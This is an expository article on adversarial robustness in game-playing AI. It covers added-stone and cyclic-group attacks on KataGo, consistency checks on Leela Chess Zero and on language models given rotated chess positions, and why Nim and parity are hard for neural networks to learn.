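In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all of them. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

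Every added stone in Go is visible, unlike a faint change to an image, but the number of added stones is a poor guide to whether the true answer has changed. A single stone can decide the game. Suppose White has surrounded a large black group whose only inner space is three empty points in a row. The group lives if Black plays the middle point, which gives it two eyes, and dies if White plays there. But a stone placed deep inside territory that one player already controls usually changes nothing.

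Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how far the influence of one stone reaches. They place a stone on a random empty point and use the open-source program KataGo to re-estimate who will own each part of the board. They repeat this for many random stones and combine the results into one number, which is high when a single stone can affect several groups and contested areas at once. In professional games the number climbs during the opening, peaks in the middle game and falls as groups become settled. Harmless stones should therefore be easiest to find late in a game. (The measure is only as reliable as KataGo's own estimates.)

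### Choosing stones that change nothing

Lan and colleagues looked for stones that change a program's prediction when added to the board but don't change who is winning. They took a position s from a recorded game and created a new position s′ by adding either one stone or one stone of each colour. When they added only one stone, they included a pass so that the same player was still to move.

The examiner, KataGo with 800 simulations per move, judges whether s and s′ are equivalent. If V is its estimate of the chance that the player to move will win, the positions count as equivalent when

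|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

When the attack adds two stones, each must also pass this test on its own. Each stone must lie inside territory that KataGo assigns to one player with near certainty, because people can quickly see that such a stone is wasted.

As a hint, the examiner also considers the move a that it judged best in s, which gives

V(s′) = max(estimate for s′, 1 − estimate for s′ after a)

The estimate after a is subtracted because it is the opponent's chance of winning. If the old best move still wins, the hint shows this even when the examiner's own search would have neglected the move.

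In a position from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself, KataGo with 50 simulations correctly chose a move on the bottom edge that captures a white group. After the attack added two irrelevant stones, one on the top edge and one on the bottom, KataGo chose to rescue four black stones instead. Even amateur players can see that the capture is worth far more than the rescue.

### Wrong estimates and losing moves

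A *value attack* aims at the program's estimate of its chance of winning, written v. It succeeds if

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η

where η is usually 0.5 or 0.7. The program must be nearly right about the original position and far off about the new one. For example, the examiner might give the player to move a 90% chance in both positions, while the program's estimate falls from 85% to 30%.

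A *policy attack* targets the program's choice of move. A position can have several good moves, and switching between them is not an error, so the examiner evaluates the position each move leads to. The program's preferred move in s must change the examiner's estimate by at most 0.15, and its preferred move in s′ must lower the estimate by at least η. The old move must also still be good in s′, and the new move must already be bad in s. A person can then check the error by comparing two moves.

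A game has about 300 positions, which together allow about 600,000 perturbed boards on average. Running the examiner on all of them would take 480 million network evaluations per game, so Lan and colleagues use two shortcuts. The first is to search backwards from the end of the game. A stone that would gain something late in the game would usually have gained something earlier too, when the area around it was less settled, so the search can mostly skip that stone in earlier positions.

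The second shortcut uses the program under test to discard boards before the examiner sees them. Since V(s′) may differ from V(s) by at most 0.1, a successful value attack requires

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ η − 0.1

This check takes one evaluation of s′ by the program and eliminated more than 99% of the boards. Against KataGo's value network with η = 0.5, the average attack tried 6,152 boards but ran the examiner only 68 times. This was about 80 times faster than running the examiner on every board, and the speedup was more than 100-fold for most of the harder attacks.

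### How often the attack succeeds

Lan and colleagues attacked four programs on 99 games between programs, between professionals, or between a program and a professional. Without tree search and at η = 0.5, adding up to two stones caused a value error in 98–100% of games and a losing move in 92–97%, depending on the program. At η = 0.7, the ranges were 84–100% and 82–93%. Even at η = 0.9, which requires an almost complete reversal, the attacks on KataGo caused value errors in 62% of games and losing moves in 48%.

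These percentages are shares of games, and an attack on a game succeeds if the search finds one harmful board anywhere in it. They can't be compared with robust accuracy on photographs, which is measured per image. Against KataGo's policy network, the search tried about 128,000 boards per game, so harmful stones are rare even though nearly every game has some.

The success rate also depends on how evenly matched the players are. When one player was much stronger than the other, the winner was often so obvious that adding stones could not mislead the networks. In 20 games between a strong version of KataGo and a much weaker one limited to 5 simulations, no single added stone led to a losing move.

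Stronger programs did not always make more robust predictions. KataGo beat Leela Zero, another open-source program, in more than 99% of games when both used 800 simulations. But finding a value error took a search of 6,152 boards with KataGo, compared with 37,533 with Leela Zero. For policy errors, however, KataGo was by far the hardest program to attack.

Tree search helps, but only once there is enough of it. Lan and colleagues tested KataGo with different numbers of simulations on 19 AlphaGo Zero games, with up to two added stones and η = 0.5:

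| Simulations per move | Games with a value error | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves, but in the detailed results that figure is for value errors. With one added stone, the share of games with a losing move rose from 84% for the network alone to 100% with 5 simulations, then fell to 21% with 50. A very short search mostly follows the policy and value networks, so it can repeat or even worsen their mistakes. The tests used 19 games, so each game accounts for about five percentage points. They stopped at 50 simulations, so they do not show how often the attack would work against a program that runs thousands.

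### The added stones are also the latest moves

Go networks receive the recent moves as well as the current board. The attack puts its stones at the end of the game record, so it also changes the apparent history of the game. That made a large difference in the example above, where KataGo's network found the capture without any search once the record ended with an earlier white move.

Lan and colleagues averaged the policy outputs for two move orders, the actual one and one that ends with different moves. This reduced the success rate of the policy attack on KataGo's network from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. So the attack works partly because the network is sensitive to the order of moves. This sensitivity is still excessive, because the best move in Go rarely depends on how the position arose.

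In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) call the perturbed inputs unrealistic, since the record implies that KataGo has just chosen a poor move. They add that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular stone would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. This is a strong objection if the aim is to beat KataGo in a real game, but it matters less if the aim is, as Lan and colleagues describe theirs, to test whether a network can judge any legal position, as a human player can.

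### How far the examiner can be trusted

This test relies on a program to judge that two boards are equivalent, whereas tests that compare rotated or mirrored boards rely on the rules of the game. Because the program can be wrong, three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu (a good club player) to 5 dan (a strong amateur), checked 100 randomly selected examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and accepted the other 10 after more thought and discussion.

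In a second check, the players saw the program's move before and after the perturbation. They recognised all the losing moves by networks without search, but only 70% of those by programs with tree search, because search removes the crudest mistakes and leaves subtler ones. The examiner's evaluation is the only evidence that the remaining 30% are losing moves.

That judgement can be wrong. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes an update to KataGo's opening databases for the small 9 × 9 board. Most lines that the 2024 version rated as draws kept that rating, but the evaluations of some other lines changed a lot. An examiner using 800 simulations on a full-sized board presumably makes larger errors.

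For value attacks, however, the exact value of V matters less than whether the two positions really are equivalent. The thresholds guarantee that the program's own estimate changes by at least

0.5 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.25

If s and s′ have the same true answer, a program whose estimates for them differ by 25 points must be wrong about at least one, regardless of the examiner's evaluation. So the amateurs' agreement that the stones are meaningless is good evidence of these errors. Policy attacks depend more on the examiner, because it has to judge correctly that the new move loses.

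The attack also misses an error when the examiner and the program under test misjudge a position in the same way, because their estimates then agree. Success rates could therefore be too low as well as too high. KataGo has at least one weakness that 800 simulations would often fail to correct. Wang and colleagues found it without an examiner, by training an opponent to beat KataGo.

### Groups that form a ring

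The weakness concerns *cyclic groups*, which are groups of stones that form a closed ring. The opponent, or adversary, exploits it with a strategy that spans a whole game rather than a small change to one position. The adversary can only place stones and pass, like any other player.

The first version of the attack exploited the scoring rules rather than using rings. Wang and colleagues scored games under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board as it stands after both players pass. Human players normally agree first on which stones are certain to be captured and remove them. The adversary secured one corner and scattered doomed stones across KataGo's much larger territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and those stones prevented KataGo's territory from counting. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

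Lan and colleagues objected that players don't usually decide a game this way, and that the adversary would lose under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under variants of these rules, and that they had configured it to use them, with its optional features for human-style scoring switched off. So KataGo made a mistake under the rules it was playing by, but the mistake provides little evidence about how well it judges stones and groups.

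The later attack answers the objection. Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against this patched version. It won by capturing a large group, which decides the game under human scoring as well:

1. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones.
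2. It gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
3. It removes the ring's last means of escape and captures it.

KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing some of the stones around it. But it typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring. In one game, KataGo could have saved the ring until the adversary played move 189, and even a beginner with a few months' experience might have found a way. When a single stone reverses the result like this but the prediction stays the same, the error is excessive invariance.

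The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It won all 1,048 games against the patched network without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation). With 10 million visits, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays ordinary Go at a novice level and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The researcher also won a game after giving the program a head start of nine stones.

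### What one stone does to a ring

Wang and colleagues also tested small perturbations. In a position from a real game, they broke a ring of stones by changing the colour of one stone. The change moved the score by at most one point and left the winner and the best next moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is excessive sensitivity, and the evidence for it does not depend on an opponent's strategy. However, the evidence comes from a few positions chosen by hand, so it does not show how often this happens.

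The researchers compared the network's internal activity on the two boards. The network's 26th layer has 256 channels, each holding one number per point of the board. Two or three of these channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels also differed strongly in other pairs of positions where one had a ring and the other did not. They did not when the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, so an arbitrary change of one stone was not enough to produce the effect.

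David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network may pass information about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, this information may come back to where it started. If the network does not detect this, it counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the ring as very safe. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, though it fits the sudden change in evaluation when the ring breaks.

More search does not reliably correct the error. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Each was the last position from which KataGo could still have won. Given a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

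### Three defences

*Training on ring positions.* In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its practice games from positions based on the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. But after further training, a new version of the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a new adversary that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers added positions from the adversary's games to the training data, which cut its win rate against the May 2024 network to 3%. A different adversary then beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training this adversary from its starting version took 293 days of computing on one graphics processor,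 compared with about 41,500 for the KataGo network.

Adversarial training on images searches for new perturbations as the network changes. Tseng and colleagues did something similar in Go over nine rounds, alternating between training a copy of KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved copy. At 256 visits, each copy soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. But the final adversary still won 42% of games against the final copy at 65,536 visits. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the KataGo copies.

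KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Such a network may evaluate local shapes well but be unable to track a large ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program plays slightly better than the best humans at 65,536 visits, but at that setting it lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it.

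| Program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original | 1,600 | 0% |
| | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 4,096 | 75% |
| | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final | 4,096 | 59% |
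| | Final | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result rules out convolution as the only cause. It is weaker evidence that transformers in general share the problem, since this one had only 16 layers and far less training than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues point out that it also lost on 13 × 13 boards, where a network should need fewer layers to follow a ring. They suspect self-play training is the cause instead. Rings are very rare in normal games, so training only on self-play does little to teach a program about them.

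### The shape inside the ring

The defences are relevant to small perturbations because the successful attacks differed in ways that look minor to a person. In the nine rounds, every adversary used a ring, but the group inside it kept changing. One adversary built a very large inner group, later ones kept it small, and the last settled on a compact diamond. A player can counter all of these in the same way, by capturing the inner group before losing the ring. Tseng and colleagues expect that anyone who knows how to beat one version could beat them all.

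KataGo's learning did not carry over in this way. Each new copy could beat all the earlier adversaries, whose games were still in its training data, but with little time to search it usually lost to the next adversary. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network used a larger, more oblong ring than the original. The ring's position and the surrounding stones also changed, so these games do not isolate the effect of the inner shape. A cleaner test would change only the inner group in a fixed position and measure the network's estimate each time.

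Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary that won without attacking a cyclic group. It made the December 2023 network give away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but far fewer with more search. Another adversary, which left many of its own stones open to capture, won 81% at 512 visits against the network from the nine rounds but only 4% at 4,096. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer classified this as another attack on a cyclic group, although it had looked like a new type.

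Retraining the adversary against the May 2023 network did, however, take much more computation for each gain in win rate than the original attack had. Wang and colleagues think that much more defensive training could make such attacks impractical by raising the computation they need. Tseng and colleagues suggest ways of generating attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more kinds.

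### KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a newspaper report on the first game, KataGo ran on four graphics cards with 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin lost that game but won the last by 11.5 points, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. The match measured how much of a head start a top professional needs and did not test the defences against cyclic attacks.

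A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the strongest Go programs through a known bug, even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him as saying that the trick is to play like a fool. He described researchers who used a very weak program to beat a strong one and then found that people could do the same, which closely matches the work published in 2023. The report names no current version of KataGo and gives no test results, so his remark is weak evidence about today's networks. The latest systematic measurements appear to be of the May 2024 network.

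## Chess: equivalent positions judged differently

Computers have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and databases called *endgame tablebases* store the results. A study of these positions can therefore look up the true answer, while the added-stone attacks in Go need an examiner to estimate it.

### When the turn decides the result

A king moves one square in any direction. A pawn moves only forwards, and if it reaches the far edge it can become a queen, which is normally enough to win. Put White's king on e4, a White pawn behind it on e3 and Black's king on e6, and leave the rest of the board empty. (The letter gives the column, and the number gives the row, counted from White's side.) The result now depends on whose turn it is:

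- If Black is to move, White wins. Black's king guards d5, e5 and f5, the three squares in front of White's king, and any move leaves at least one of them unguarded. White's king steps onto it and can then escort the pawn to the far edge.
- If White is to move, the game is a draw. The pawn cannot advance because its own king is in the way, and wherever White's king goes, Black's king can keep it off the three squares.

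Moving the pawn back one square, to e2, turns the draw into a win. White can then play the pawn to e3, which reaches the first position with Black to move.

*Zugzwang*, German for "compulsion to move", means that a player has to move and every move worsens their position. With the pawn on e3, whichever player has the turn is in zugzwang. Zugzwang is common when few pieces are left and very rare earlier in the game, when having the move is nearly always an advantage.

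Zhou and Riis report that the network of Leela Chess Zero generally handles zugzwang poorly, along with waiting moves, which only pass the turn to the opponent. One of their examples is a chess position built to copy a variant of Nim. In another, from a game against the program Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves that a conventional chess search would typically find almost instantly.

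Those are selected examples. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on every three- and four-piece position in which the choice of move can change the result, except trivial endings. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

| Ending | Positions | Mistakes, policy network alone | Mistakes, 400 simulations |
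|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| King and rook against king and rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| King and queen against king and rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| King and pawn against king and pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

An early version of the network, 60 updates after random play, made 390 mistakes with king and pawn against king. The later network had therefore learned nearly everything about this ending, which is full of zugzwang, through training. The test leaves out both versions of the example above because in each one every move leads to the same result. But a program has to account for the zugzwang one move earlier, when it chooses where to put its king.

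Some of the remaining errors are cases of excessive invariance. In one position, White can win by moving the king to d3 but only draw by moving it to the adjacent square, c3. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, Leela's value network rated the winning move 0.85 and the drawing move 0.91. The search kept choosing the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares the two programs on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish chose a wrong move in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela did so in 1.32% and 1.07%. The hardest case was drawn positions with queen against rook, where Stockfish went wrong 9.6% of the time and Leela 4.6%. Both programs made far fewer mistakes in the four groups of positions that were retested with a search of 400 positions.

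*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), which constructs network weights instead of training them, finds that a feed-forward network of limited depth can express a perfect checkmating policy for king and rook, or king and queen, against a lone king. The rook ending cannot be won without zugzwang, where having to move worsens a player's position, so such a network can represent at least some sharp changes in the true answer.

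### Comparing a program's answers with each other

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for errors without knowing the true answer. If the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on stand in a known relation P, their true answers must stand in a relation Q. A consistent model f therefore satisfies

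P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, P might be "these two positions are mirror images" and Q "these two evaluations are equal". When P holds but Q does not, at least one evaluation is wrong, as with the added stones in Go, but the check does not identify which. If the evaluations of two equivalent positions differ by d, at least one is wrong by d/2 or more.

The researchers applied four checks to Leela, with 400 simulations per evaluation:

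- *Mirroring.* White and Black exchange their whole setups, and the turn passes to the other colour. The player to move has the same prospects as before.
- *Forced moves.* If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the value of the position.
- *Recommended moves.* The evaluation should stay about the same after the move that Leela considers best.
- *Rotations and reflections.* Turning or reflecting the board preserves the value if there are no pawns and neither side can castle (a special move of king and rook from their starting squares).

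The first three checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the last check the researchers generated 200,000 random boards with the same four pieces on each side. The table shows how often Leela's evaluations differed by more than a given amount, on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
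|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the first takes the largest difference across seven transformed copies of each board, which gives more chances of finding a large one. The results for mirroring are probably so good because AlphaZero-style networks receive the board from the perspective of the player to move. A mirrored position is then almost the same input, so the network needs to learn very little to pass the check.

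### Small differences and large ones

With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so its true value is 1, 0 or −1. An evaluation of 0.30 expresses uncertainty about which of these is correct. If the rotated board gets 0.36, at least one of the two evaluations must be off by at least 0.03, but 0.30 was already at least 0.30 away from any possible true value. The discrepancy therefore reveals almost no error that wasn't already known, and both numbers still mean "somewhat better for the player to move". At worst, it might change which of two nearly equal moves is chosen.

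If the evaluations of two equivalent positions differ by more than 1, at least one of them is wrong by more than 0.5. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

Differences above 0.5 after a recommended move occurred in 0.03% of positions, or about one in 3,300, so an average over all positions would hide them. A program that makes 40 moves a game from similar positions would encounter one roughly every 80 games. It could still play far better than any human, so the results of whole games reveal little about these errors.

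### More simulations and a better search for errors

Running more simulations makes Leela more consistent, but each additional simulation helps less. With a single simulation, 32.9% of evaluations changed by more than 0.1 after the recommended move, and 3.2% changed by more than 0.5. With 400 simulations, the figures were 2.6% and 0.03%. An eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 simulations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

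Fluri and colleagues also searched for boards that Leela judges inconsistently, using a genetic algorithm:

1. Generate 1,000 random boards without pawns.
2. Score each one by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board is turned by 180°.
3. Select boards with high scores, exchange some pieces between them and make small random changes.
4. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with new boards.

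They compared this with random sampling, with 50,000 boards for each method and 1,600 simulations per evaluation.

| Difference in evaluation | Random boards | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The paper reports that the genetic algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, but only for differences above 0.75. In the first run, the rates were 0.09% and 0.01%, or about 45 boards and 5, and the ratio is imprecise with so few boards. The genetic algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling, so it would have done worse in a count of every difference above 0.05. It also uses only Leela's outputs, while gradient attacks on images use the network's weights, so a stronger search might well find more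 failures.

Inconsistent evaluations are not peculiar to neural networks. Stockfish can evaluate positions with a small network or with an older formula that chess experts wrote by hand, and both versions failed all four checks in some positions. To match Leela's playing strength, the version with the network had to examine about 81,000 positions per evaluation, and the version with the formula about 4.1 million. The formula gave more consistent results at those settings. But with only 81,000 positions, it was about as inconsistent as the network or worse, which suggests that the amount of search mattered more than the evaluation method. (Stockfish's figures are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win long before it has found a forced checkmate.)

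### Language models and rotated boards

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave similar tests to six general-purpose language models. The models received each position in FEN, a standard text code that lists the pieces row by row, starting from Black's side of the board. They had to return an evaluation in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers called two evaluations consistent if they differed by at most 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

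Their rotation test turned the board by 180° without changing the colours of the pieces. The researchers removed all the pawns because rotating them would change the true evaluation. For example, a White pawn on e7, one step from becoming a queen, would move to d2, five steps further back. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original position allowed castling and the rotated one did not. Those pairs are only approximately equivalent, but the discrepancy in Stockfish's evaluations is much too small to explain the results.

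All six models failed, with the share of consistent pairs ranging from 1.6% for DeepSeek Chat to 10.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but they failed in different ways. GPT-5.1 usually gave two ordinary scores that disagreed, and 352 of these 366 pairs differed by more than 300 centipawns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed a forced checkmate for at least one position in 274 pairs, although Stockfish had found none.

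The paper's original abstract singled out GPT-5.1 for a catastrophic loss of accuracy under rotation, with an average difference of more than 2,500 centipawns. The revised text rejects the comparison because the average includes only pairs with two ordinary scores, which covers most of GPT-5.1's failures but only 48 of Claude's 500 pairs.

### Misreading the board or misjudging it

Many of the rotation failures were refusals to evaluate the position. The models refused 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In 818 of the refusals, the reason given was that one side had more than one king. Every position had exactly one king of each colour, so the models had misread the notation. Rotation puts the White pieces where FEN usually lists the Black ones, which makes the text unfamiliar even though the position is legal.

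GPT-5.1's 352 conflicting pairs are harder to interpret. It may have misread the rotated boards and evaluated the wrong positions, or read them correctly and still judged them differently. Asking it to list the pieces before giving a score would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not do this.

Neural networks can avoid misreading the board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trained small networks to work out the current board from the list of moves in a game. The best network reconstructed the whole board correctly 99.7% of the time, while the smallest transformer did so only 26% of the time. These networks had a single task and read moves instead of FEN, so the result shows only that a network can learn to track a chess board exactly.

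Gentler changes caused fewer failures. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 73.2% of pairs when the researchers reflected the board from left to right, which keeps every piece in its row. It was consistent on 97.4% when they described a position in words instead of FEN, though these positions came from familiar openings. Across reflection, exchange of colours and change of format, 13.0% to 40.9% of the pairs with two ordinary scores still differed by more than 300 centipawns, depending on the model. Each model evaluated each input only once, so some of the disagreement could arise because a model gives different answers to the same input. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, and all six date from 2025, so newer models that reason at length may do much better.

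A model can also be consistent but wrong, so *TsuGO* (2026), a set of Go problems for language models about whether groups of stones live or die, measures consistency and correctness separately. To test consistency, it rotates and reflects the board or swaps the colours, and checks whether the model gives an equivalent answer.

Song and colleagues tested the opposite case too, with pairs of positions one move apart that look similar in FEN but have different values. A function f that gets two such positions u and v right must be steep between them:

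steepness of f ≥ |true value of u − true value of v| / distance between the inputs

They suggest that a model answering without reasoning may learn too smooth a function and underestimate decisive advantages. Their results neither confirm nor refute this. The size of the change in GPT-5.1's evaluation differed from that in Stockfish's by 298 centipawns on average, but this measure does not show whether GPT-5.1 reacted too little or too much. Some errors were clearly overestimates. In a separate set of positions with only one legal move, 162 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 495 answers reported a forced checkmate, although Stockfish's fairly shallow search had found none.

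## Nim: one counter can reverse the result

Charles Bouton published a complete solution to Nim in 1901. It identifies which player can force a win from any position and which changes to the position reverse that result.

### The winning rule

Write each heap size in binary, line up the digits and add each column without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The result is the *nim-sum*. With perfect play, the player to move loses if the nim-sum is zero and wins otherwise. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

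| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is binary 010, or 2, so the player to move wins. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which have a nim-sum of zero. This is the only winning move out of 12.

Write ⊕ for addition without carrying. Two facts prove the rule:

- Every move from a zero nim-sum leads to a non-zero one. Changing a heap from a to b changes the nim-sum by a ⊕ b, which is zero only if a = b.
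- Some move from a non-zero nim-sum s leads to zero. Find the leftmost 1 in s and choose a heap x that also has a 1 in that column. Replacing x with x ⊕ s makes the nim-sum zero. It is a legal move because the 1 in that column becomes a 0, which makes x ⊕ s smaller than x.

A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can therefore do so again after every reply. Because the heaps keep shrinking, that player eventually takes the last counter.

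### How often a removal reverses the result

By the first fact, every removal from a lost position makes it a won position. Won positions are much less sensitive. A removal reverses the result only if it brings the nim-sum to exactly zero, which requires reducing a heap of size x to x ⊕ s. Often x ⊕ s is larger than x, so no removal from that heap can work. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, for example, the heap of 4 would have to grow to 6, or the heap of 5 to 7. Eleven of the 12 possible removals leave the position won, including all three that take a single counter.

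Lost positions are also rare. A board that starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 has 3,840 possible positions, and only 384 of them are lost. This is because for any sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one size of the last makes the nim-sum zero. A program that always answered "won" would be right 90% of the time, but it would be wrong about every lost position, where removing any single counter changes the result.

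If no heap has more than one counter, the nim-sum is just parity, so every removal reverses the result.

### Hiding one heap

Suppose someone covers the last heap on that board, which can hold 0 to 9 counters. The nim-sum of the other four is at most 7, so exactly one of the ten possible sizes makes the position lost. If all ten sizes are equally likely, the position has a 10% chance of being lost whatever the other four heaps contain, so seeing them doesn't help predict the winner.

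Zhou and Riis contrast this with chess and Go, where the visible part of a partly covered board usually gives some indication of who is ahead. Their claim that covering a small, unknown number of counters in Nim removes all such information is a little too broad, because the position is certainly won if the covered heap has at most one counter and the visible heaps have a nim-sum of 5.

A chess network can learn early that an extra queen is good, and then refine its judgement. Each improvement makes its search better, which gives it better games to learn from. By contrast, Nim may have no useful partial rule for a network to start from.

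### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is an extreme case of the same property. If each bit of a string is independently and equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing all but one of the bits doesn't help to predict the parity.

Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, summarise what this does to training. They draw on a 2017 theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about the 2ⁿ parity functions on strings of n bits, one for each choice of which bits to count. The gradient that adjusts the network's weights should depend on which of these functions is the target. But its variance across the targets is at most

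C / 2ⁿ

where C depends on the network's current weights but not on the target. For 30 bits, 2ⁿ is about a billion, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever function the network is supposed to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that their network did no better than guessing at that length.

The theorem concerns learning from uniformly random strings, and networks can still represent parity. A recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, only needs to remember whether the count so far is odd or even, and researchers have set suitable weights by hand. Zhou and Riis trained a 16-unit LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to compute the parity of 20-bit strings perfectly.

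Whether a network learns parity can depend on its training examples. In an exercise that OpenAI proposed, an LSTM failed to learn parity from 100,000 random strings of length 50, but succeeded when the lengths varied from 1 to 50. Strings with few ones also help, because each bit is then correlated with the parity. If each of 100 bits has a 1% chance of being 1, the string is odd about 57% of the time when a given bit is 1, and 43% of the time when it is 0. With equally likely bits, both figures are 50%. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) proves that training on such sparse strings first, before the full mixture, can make parity easier to learn.

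### Wrong labels

Self-play should provide a similar progression, because every game ends with a nearly empty board. But it labels each position by who went on to win the game, so a position gets the wrong label if the eventual winner was losing at that point and won because the opponent later made a mistake.

Wrong labels must be very common at the start of training. Each player faces about half the positions, so about half the labels are "lost". On a board with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 counters, only 6.4% of positions are actually lost. If early, nearly random games visited a typical mix of these positions, at least 44% of the labels would be wrong.

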